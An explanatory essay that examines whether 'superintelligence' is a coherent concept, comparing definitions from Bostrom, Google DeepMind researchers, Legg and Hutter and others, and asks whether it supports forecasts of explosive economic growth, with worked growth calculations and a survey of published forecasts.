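# Is superintelligence a coherent idea, and does it justify forecasts of explosive economic growth?

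## The two questions and how they are connected

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans, or even large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some economists, AI researchers and company executives expect such systems, or weaker ones developed on the way to them, to speed up economic growth enormously. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated that output per person in the most advanced economies had grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Forecasters at the high end think AI could bring annual growth of 15%, 30% or more.

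Sceptics raise two objections to this expectation. Some say that the term "superintelligence" is incoherent, which would make any forecast based on it meaningless. Others accept the term but doubt that any AI, however capable, could make a whole economy grow so fast.

The idea of superintelligence is older than the economic forecasts based on it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

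### The chain of claims

Getting from Good's machine to a booming economy takes four steps:

1. AI matches humans. Developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks.
2. AI improves AI. Once AI can do the research that makes AI better, progress speeds itself up, and superintelligence is the expected product.
3. AI replaces labour and speeds up research in general. Firms put AI and robots to work where they used to employ people, and AI scientists add to the stock of technology.
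4. Output explodes.

The move from the third step to the fourth is the least obvious. In an ordinary economy, investment alone cannot sustain growth, because machines need people to run them. If a factory keeps adding machines but not staff, eventually all its workers are busy and another machine adds almost nothing to output. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investing in capital also adds labour, and this limit no longer applies. More capital then yields more output, which pays for more capital. Davidson describes a second loop through research, in which more ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas.

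Economists who reject the forecast do not necessarily reject this logic. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "Probably not", but they stress that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. A slightly extended version of the model they teach to undergraduates produces explosive growth when given innocuous-looking numbers. They doubt whether the real economy meets the model's assumptions.

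The steps also depend on each other less than the chain suggests. Davidson's argument needs AI that substitutes very well for human workers in production and research, but not AI that surpasses them. Machines no cleverer than a competent employee would start both loops if they were cheap and firms could make as many as they liked. So even if superintelligence were an incoherent idea, much of the case for explosive growth would remain. It is also possible to accept an explosion in AI capabilities without forecasting explosive growth. Moll and Imas think that such an explosion is already under way, but they still call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

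Superintelligence would mainly speed up automation. An AI that far outperformed human engineers might quickly solve the problems that hold automation up, such as making robots that can do a plumber's job. Scenarios from the AI company Anthropic give some idea of how much growth could depend on this speed. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include an "extreme" case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15% a year. They attach no probability to it. Anthropic's plain-language version, *What will our economic future look like?*, adds that this case would probably require AI that improves itself, which is the second step in the chain.

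### Three complaints in the word "incoherent"

The writer Kevin Kelly argues on the blog The Technium that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". Calling a concept "meaningless" or "incoherent" can mean at least three things: that it contradicts itself, that it is too vague to apply, or that nobody can measure what it names. Each objection requires different evidence and would weaken the growth forecast differently.

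A concept contradicts itself when its own definition rules out every possible instance, as with a married bachelor or a largest whole number. Superintelligence, usually defined only as performance far above the human level, does not appear to do this. Machines have long beaten every human at arithmetic and chess, and there is no evident contradiction in one system doing the same across a long list of other tasks. A more ambitious definition, such as a machine that can answer every well-posed mathematical question, would be a problem because logicians have proved that no algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

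A more serious objection is that the definition is vague. "Far exceeds", "nearly all" and "cognitive task" have no precise boundaries, so two careful people could disagree about whether a system qualifies. But most useful words are vague in this way. No particular sum of money makes a person rich, yet some people clearly are. A vague concept fails only if it has no clear cases, or if the argument depends on exactly where the boundary lies. Vagueness does weaken forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, because a forecaster can always say afterwards that a system did or did not count. It weakens forecasts of economic output much less, because AI's effect on output depends on which tasks it can do and at what cost, whatever people call it.

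Kelly's argument best supports the complaint about measurement. If one system is better at mathematics and another at persuasion, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give each skill, and there are no natural facts that determine the weights. We can still rank one system above another, whatever the weights, if it is at least as good at everything and better at some things. The problem is more serious for the phrase "intelligence explosion". An explosion is a quantity growing at a rising rate, and if intelligence has no scale, then neither "twice as intelligent" nor a rate of growth in intelligence has a clear meaning. Economists mostly avoid this problem by measuring other things, such as hours of research, the share of tasks that machines perform, or output itself.

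A coherent concept may describe something that will never exist. "A person who runs 100 metres in three seconds" is clear, free of contradiction and easy to check with a stopwatch, but there will never be one. Nor does a failed prediction prove that the idea behind it is confused. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, a prediction that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (available from The Decoder). Good was wrong about the date, which counts against his reasons for expecting the machine so soon but is little evidence about whether the idea makes sense.

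### How economists measure growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Economists remove the effect of price changes to get real GDP, and add up every country's GDP to get gross world product. The growth rate is the percentage by which one of these figures rises in a year. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, faster than output per person has grown in rich countries, partly because the world's population has grown too.

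A rise in the level of GDP is easy to confuse with a rise in its growth rate, but explosive growth requires gains that continue. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises an article by the growth economist Charles Jones, includes an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP ends up 19% higher. Spread over 20 years, that gain adds slightly less than 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and the extra growth stops once the change is complete.

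Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In a common textbook formula,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and A is TFP. Nobody observes A directly. Economists work it out as the part of growth that extra machines and extra workers cannot explain:

growth of A ≈ growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1−α) × growth of L.

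Suppose the capital share is 0.4, about the present US figure. If output grows by 2.5% in a year when capital grows by 3% and labour by 0.5%, capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.3. The remaining 1 point is TFP growth. People often treat TFP as a measure of technology, but it also reflects better management and errors in the data.

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, differs from total factor productivity (TFP) because it also rises when workers get more equipment. This difference matters when comparing forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a compilation of published estimates, includes one by OECD economists in which AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. In the same scenarios, AI adds 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

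Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP can fail to track either technology or prosperity. One reason is that statisticians weight each product by its share of spending, so a product that becomes nearly free counts for little, however much of it people use. Technology could in principle advance rapidly while measured growth stayed ordinary.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

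Exponential growth has a constant rate, so output doubles at regular intervals. If Y is output and g is the growth rate, then dY/dt = gY. Steady growth of 30% a year is very fast, but it is still exponential.

Under hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with the level of output:

dY/dt = gY^(1+b), with b greater than zero.

If starting output is 1, g is 2% and b is 1, output grows at first by 2% a year, then by 4% once it has doubled and by 8% once it has quadrupled. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Since each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 50 years, at which point the formula gives infinite output.

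Davidson lists among the objections to some growth models that they imply infinite output, which no economy will produce. A believer in explosive growth can agree that the equation would stop describing the economy once resources or physical limits began to constrain it, and argue that the important question is how fast growth had become by then. The feedback loops in the chain of claims produce this accelerating pattern only if they are strong enough. Weaker loops raise output without making growth speed up.

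### What growth rates mean over 15 years

Growth rates are hard to picture, so Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual rate this implies. If output grows at an annual rate g, after 15 years it is (1 + g)^15 times its starting level.

| Annual growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
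| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times | 35 years |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | 15 years |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times | 2.6 years |

If incomes kept pace with output, someone earning $50,000 today would earn about $67,000 after 15 years at 2% annual growth, $100,000 at 4.7%, $500,000 at 16.6% and more than $2.5 million at 30%. Moll and Imas also point out that growth will not jump overnight, and after a slow start, later growth must be faster to reach the same output. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling output by year 15 takes about 6% a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes about 25% a year.

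"Explosive" growth conventionally means growth of about 30% a year or more. Davidson defined it as growth of gross world product above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate, and the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used the same threshold, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out. The threshold is a round number, and much slower growth would still be extraordinary. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, 12% a year would match the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Those economies were catching up and could copy technology from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

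### How far apart the forecasts are

At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.71% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Moll and Imas regard overall growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they decline to call it a forecast. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of about 10–15%. GATE, a model that Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025, gives growth of 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings. Erdil himself does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. These figures measure different things, but converting between TFP and GDP would not nearly close a gap of several hundredfold.

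In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace the wide disagreement among informed people largely to the first step in the chain: AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. They add that the low estimates consider only what recent models could do. This explanation fits Acemoglu's figure well, but not the position of Moll and Imas, who describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and disagree with the optimists only about its economic effects.

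Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August 2026 on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and Moll and one partner staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds the bet breaks even if the probability of such a year is 20%, so MacAskill's side should think the probability is higher than that and Moll's side should think it is lower. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession can't decide the bet. The result depends only on output, so the two sides can settle the bet without agreeing on what superintelligence is.

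## How superintelligence is defined

Most definitions of superintelligence describe a system that performs far better than some group of people on some range of tasks. They differ over who the people are, which tasks count and how big the gap must be. A machine that beats a typical adult at most tasks may be far from beating an entire research field, yet writers use the same word for both. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call this kind of problem an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term hides disagreement about what people are trying to build. They focus on "AGI" but think "superintelligence" has the same problem.

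### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the term means any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". This definition concerns only performance, so the system need not be conscious and may work in any way. O'Neill and colleagues use nearly the same definition but add that a superintelligence can potentially set its own goals. That addition matters more for safety than for economic output, since a system that only followed instructions could do just as much work.

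It is less clear which humans the system has to exceed. In 1997 Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another version, about intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds", and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. The choice of humans makes a big difference. A typical adult cannot do research mathematics, so a program that proved one minor new theorem would greatly exceed typical adults in that field but remain far behind the best mathematicians.

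Bostrom also describes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- **Speed.** The system does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a 40-year career in about two weeks.
- **Collective.** The system consists of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, their combined performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.
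- **Quality.** The system is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

Speed is the easiest of these forms to understand, because a tester could measure it by timing tasks that people can do, without placing minds on a scale of intelligence. The collective form must meet a much higher standard, because "any current cognitive system" presumably includes companies and scientific communities. Quality is the hardest to define. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes it as the ability to do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks they can do.

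The three forms do not clearly meet the general definition. A quality superintelligence that was no better than people at ordinary tasks would not exceed them "in virtually all domains". Whether a speed superintelligence meets the definition depends on whether the tasks have deadlines. A typical mind running a thousand times faster would outperform people when time is short, but it might never find a proof that only a great mathematician could find.

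### Levels of performance and generality

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make such comparisons more precise. They rate systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks they can do that well). They compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is judged against that of fluent, literate adults.

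| Level | Minimum performance | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
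| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess program Stockfish, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is Level 5 performance combined with generality. Morris and colleagues count no existing system as superintelligent. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" in September 2023, so that rating is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

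Level 5 requires more than any one person can do, because the best chess player, the best translator and the best chemist are different people and the system has to beat them all. But it can beat them by any margin, whereas Bostrom's definition requires a large gap, and it doesn't have to beat people working in teams. On some tasks, nothing can do better than the best humans. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, for example. Any workable version of Level 5 must therefore apply to "most tasks" or "virtually all tasks", not "all tasks".

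Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since generally intelligent people also have weak spots. They propose a test to which people keep adding new tasks, but they do not build one. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a further objection from the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme treats systems as either "narrow" or "general", with no levels in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives generality several levels, one of which requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains.

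Two other choices in the scheme matter for economics. It doesn't require physical tasks, so a superintelligence might be unable to lay bricks. It also classifies systems by what they could do, even if nobody uses them, so a superintelligence barred by law from every workplace might add nothing to GDP. OpenAI defines AGI in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this at about Level 4, so some definitions of AGI require far more than the ability of a typical human.

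### Outperforming a whole field of experts

Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In their example, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also be at least ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, it would have to beat 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

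The 2010 date keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a comparison with "humans" means little unless we specify which tools they can use. Morris and colleagues had already raised this problem with the example of self-driving cars, which arguably should be compared with drivers who have modern safety aids. If the experts in the definition of superintelligence could use any technology, they could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, so no machine could clearly outperform humanity.

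The experts have ten years to invent things, so fixing the date does not completely freeze technology. AlexNet, the neural network that helped to start the current boom in AI, appeared in 2012, and a well-organised group might have built it sooner and gone further. Genewein and colleagues assume only that the experts could not build a superintelligence. This seems reasonable, but it leaves some doubt about how good the experts' tools would be by the end of the ten years.

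Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. Under it, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Chess is a narrow example, since a grandmaster can add little to a top engine's moves. They reject this definition for two reasons. First, it may set a much higher bar, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might still contribute something long after AI had overtaken unaided experts. Second, the name wrongly suggests that people would no longer be needed. Even if they could add nothing to the machine's thinking, people would still have to direct it towards results they find useful and worthwhile.

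Nobody can run the expert test literally, but AI's achievements give some idea of how close it has come in particular fields. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has constructed a proof of "blow-up" in the equations of fluid flow under an outside force and, in a separate run, translated 500,000 lines of code into a different programming language in under two weeks. AI has solved some individual problems that a whole field had failed to solve, but their definition of superintelligence requires such performance in almost every field. They describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

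A system that only matched human experts, but did so in every field, would have a range that no person has ever had. Genewein and colleagues accept that this would arguably be a form of superintelligence, although it falls short of their own standard. They also count millions of copies working in parallel as one system, so a superintelligence need not contain any single brilliant mind.

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes a more practical test. It scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including planning, memory and tool use, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises lopsided systems. For example, two equally weighted scores of 1 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of about 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.1. To reach the top level, superintelligence, a system must beat groups of experts by significant margins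 in every family of tasks. Testers still have to choose the tasks and weights. The scale also includes physical ability and economic throughput, which Morris and colleagues deliberately do not require, so the two schemes could classify the same machine differently.

### The Legg-Hutter score

All these definitions measure intelligence against people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to define machine intelligence without mentioning people. Their informal definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions and gives rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head.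 If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer program can describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is its score.
- **μ** is one environment, including the rewards that define the goal.
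- **E** is the set of all computable environments in which total reward cannot exceed 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (It has nothing to do with K for capital.) The length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the program would run.
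- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complex one of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 0.1125. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simple environment and the maximum of 1 in the complex one would score only about 0.063.

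Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can take an equally weighted average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. People do better on intelligence tests if they expect the simpler pattern, and machines do better on Legg and Hutter's measure if they do the same.

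*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining universal intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that any definition of intelligence includes judgements about which abilities are desirable, and they cite universal intelligence as a definition that is presented as purely technical. Legg and Hutter would reply that computation does not belong to any particular culture. But they admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, so the score may not give a unique ranking.

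Specialised machines get low scores, which is sensible. Deep Blue scores below a simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them, because Deep Blue can only play chess. A human's score is much harder to estimate. Legg and Hutter suggest that people, whose brains are specialised for processing what they see and hear, might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms. So the formula defines intelligence but doesn't settle what counts as superintelligence, because nobody knows the human score that a machine would have to exceed.

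AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and giving simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has to learn which environment it is in, and other agents can earn more reward in some environments, but no agent has a higher average reward across all environments, weighted by their initial probabilities.

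No computer can run AIXI, because its calculations depend on Kolmogorov complexity, and there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that describes something. The Legg-Hutter score is incomputable for the same reason, though testers can estimate it. Legg and Hutter suggest testing the agent in environments made from randomly generated programs and weighting the results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test.

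Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only as background. It supports their view that intelligence forms a continuum from today's machines up to AIXI, so they conclude that AGI and superintelligence do not need exact thresholds. They say they are not using the score literally, and they suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the score more relevant to the economy, but someone would again have to decide which tasks count.

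### Does Bostrom change the meaning of "intelligence"?

A definition can be consistent while an argument that uses it is not. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, accuses Bostrom of moving between three meanings of "intelligence":

1. the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do;
2. a single measurable quantity, rather like IQ;
3. skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

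Fodor thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion needs two of these definitions at once. Like Good, Bostrom reasons that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI, which follows if intelligence means broad ability. But Bostrom then assumes that intelligence grows at a rate that depends on its current level, which requires it to be a single quantity. Fodor argues that if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, the equation has no single variable to describe. He adds that a machine could have a high level of a single quantity like IQ and still be unable to design AI.

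Bostrom's writing partly supports the charge. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) includes superiority at inventing in its definition of superintelligence, which is the broad meaning. His 2014 book describes an intelligence explosion as a rise in a system's "level of intelligence", which sounds like a single quantity. But in the same sentence, Bostrom writes that the system might start out "sub-human in most respects" while having a special talent for coding and AI research. He also expects early AIs to have very different strengths and weaknesses from people. The explosion in this passage starts from skill at AI research and requires neither broad superiority nor a high IQ.

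Nor does self-reinforcing growth require a single variable. A commenter on Fodor's essay pointed out that an AI could improve several abilities at once. Suppose x is skill at writing code, y is skill at designing experiments, and each helps to improve the other:

dx/dt = a × y and dy/dt = b × x, with a and b greater than zero.

Both skills end up growing exponentially at the rate √(ab). If a is 0.04 and b is 0.25 per year, that is about 10% a year. Nothing in the equations represents "intelligence". A weaker form of Fodor's objection still applies, because designing AI may require many abilities in the right balance, and one that failed to improve could hold back the rest. Whether that would happen depends on how AI research works, and defining "intelligence" more carefully would not answer it.

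Fodor's other main example is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom does use the third, narrower meaning here, but he says so in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where intelligence means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis is harder to apply to a machine that exceeds people in virtually all domains, because those domains include reflecting on one's goals and arguing about ethics. Fodor finds it extraordinarily unlikely that such a machine would keep an absurd goal. Bostrom could answer that reasoning well about ethics is different from caring about it, and the commenter observed that some famous intellectuals have made terrible moral errors. Either way, extending a claim about planning ability to a machine with every human ability requires further argument.

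Fodor therefore found places where Bostrom's argument needs more support, but no contradiction in the definition of superintelligence. The case for an intelligence explosion can refer to skill at AI research instead of using the disputed word.

### The definitions compared

None of the definitions below contradicts itself, as long as those that require outperforming people make exceptions for tasks that people already do as well as possible. The definitions differ much more in how far anyone could apply them.

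| Definition | Consistent? | Usable in practice? | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | Yes, but vague about which humans | Only in clear cases | Excludes systems with one skill, such as Stockfish |
| Bostrom's speed form | Yes | Yes, given a list of tasks and a stopwatch | Excludes fast machines that lack the range of a human mind |
| Bostrom's collective form | Yes, though "current" needs a date | With difficulty | Excludes today's companies and research communities, which set the bar |
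| Bostrom's quality form | Yes, but the vaguest of the three | Hardly, without examples of the tasks | No clear cases |
| Morris and colleagues: better than every human on most tasks | Yes | Partly; there is no agreed list of tasks | Excludes AlphaFold and Stockfish as superhuman but narrow |
| Genewein and colleagues: better than tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Yes | Only through indirect evidence | Excludes AlphaFold, AlphaGo and current general models |
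| Human obsolescence | Yes | Within single fields | Chess engines come close in chess alone |
| Chojecki: beats groups of experts in every family of tasks | Yes | Yes, once testers fix the tasks and weights | Excludes systems with one skill |
| High Legg-Hutter score | Yes, for a given reference machine | Only by estimation, with no known human score | Deep Blue scores very low |
| AIXI | Yes | No; it is incomputable | Excludes every machine that anyone could build |

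## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

Critics think a single number cannot show whether a machine has surpassed people, because intelligence is more like athletic ability than height. A decathlon has one winner only because officials chose ten events and a table for converting times and distances into points. Other events or another table would sometimes produce a different winner.

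### The case against a single scale

In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has more than one dimension. If it had only one, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and Kelly knows of no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other respects. Kelly sees the same unevenness in calculators and search engines. He expects AI to become different from people rather than superior to them, and predicts that no single system will outdo people at everything they do.

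The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Their definition of intelligence resembles Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that anyone could turn it into a single score without arbitrary choices. Suppose someone lists every type of cognitive task, gives each a weight, and grades a system on all of them to produce a single score. Someone else could draw up an equally plausible list and get a very different score. For example, recognising objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of mental processing, but it may have little in common with solving word puzzles. Omitting vision from the list would ignore a large part of human thought, but including it means choosing how much weight to give it.

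Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities and makes mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence. By the same reasoning, one bizarre error does not show that an AI lacks broad ability. A high IQ score does not show that an AI has broad ability either, since the evidence linking IQ scores to other skills comes from studies of humans.

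Both works also predict that people will keep some advantages over any machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider this likely for as long as AI and brains work differently. The prediction is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence will exist, but it makes sense only if the phrase "outperform people at virtually every task" is meaningful.

### No free lunch

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to the word "general". They argue that people are specialists who feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player ever, but he is no match for programs that are fairly easy to write. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

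Their mathematical argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, no method of learning or searching does better on average than any other. Suppose a program sees the digits 0, 0 and has to guess whether the next is 0 or 1. If the sequences 000 and 001 count equally, the program will be right half the time whether it always repeats the last digit, always switches, or tosses a coin. A method can beat the coin only if some sequences are more common than others.

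Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources prevent any feasible AI from being good at everything a computer can do. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it at those. Kelly states a similar engineering rule, that a tool that does everything cannot outperform specialised tools.

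Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already answered an earlier version of LeCun's argument. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", but accepted that the theorem constrains any practical, finite system. Hassabis makes a weaker claim for the brain than Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. He says it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

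They are probably right about people, but this does little to weaken the idea of superintelligence. The theorem averages over all possible problems, and nearly all of those have no pattern and are of no interest to anyone. Averaged that way, a person does no better than random guessing, so "superhuman" and "subhuman" would both be meaningless. The problems people actually face are full of patterns, and some methods are much better than others at finding them.

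A superintelligence only has to outperform people, so the argument from limited resources is also wrong to compare it with the best specialised program at every task. A system that played worse chess than the program Stockfish could still beat Magnus Carlsen, or it could run Stockfish.

How much a system's breadth reduces its performance on individual tasks is an empirical question. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, early large language models, trained to predict the next piece of text on fairly unfiltered web pages, overtook narrower, specialised programs on many language tasks.

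Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps in human skills. This goal drops the word "general" but keeps most of what a forecast of explosive growth would need. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns new tasks. Learning time can be measured in standard units, but if one system learns chess faster and another learns plumbing faster, ranking them still requires someone to decide how much each task counts.

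### When the weights do not matter

Much can depend on that decision. For example, three agents might take three tests, each scored from 0 to 1, and two examiners might average the results with different weights.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Average with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
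| C | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.94 |

The first examiner ranks B above A, and the second ranks A above B. The order flips when task 1 gets a weight of 0.6, if tasks 2 and 3 split the rest equally. The scores don't show which examiner is right.

The Legg-Hutter score also has this problem, because its weights depend on a reference machine that somebody has to choose. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) proves that for any agent a computer can run, however simple, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. On such a machine, the shortest programs describe worlds that penalize any departure from that agent's behavior. AIXI, the theoretically optimal agent, can score close to the minimum if its designer and its examiner use different reference machines. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

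*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) similarly concludes that a claim of artificial general intelligence has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. The concept is therefore relative, but it can be clear once these are specified, just as a train's speed is clear once we know whether it is measured relative to the ground or to another train.

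Majumdar also proves that a system can lose its status after a tiny change in the mix of tasks. Suppose the standard is success on 99% of tasks. A machine at exactly 99% falls short if an examiner gives even slightly more weight to a task it fails. A machine at 99.9% can withstand a larger change, so this fragility mainly affects borderline cases.

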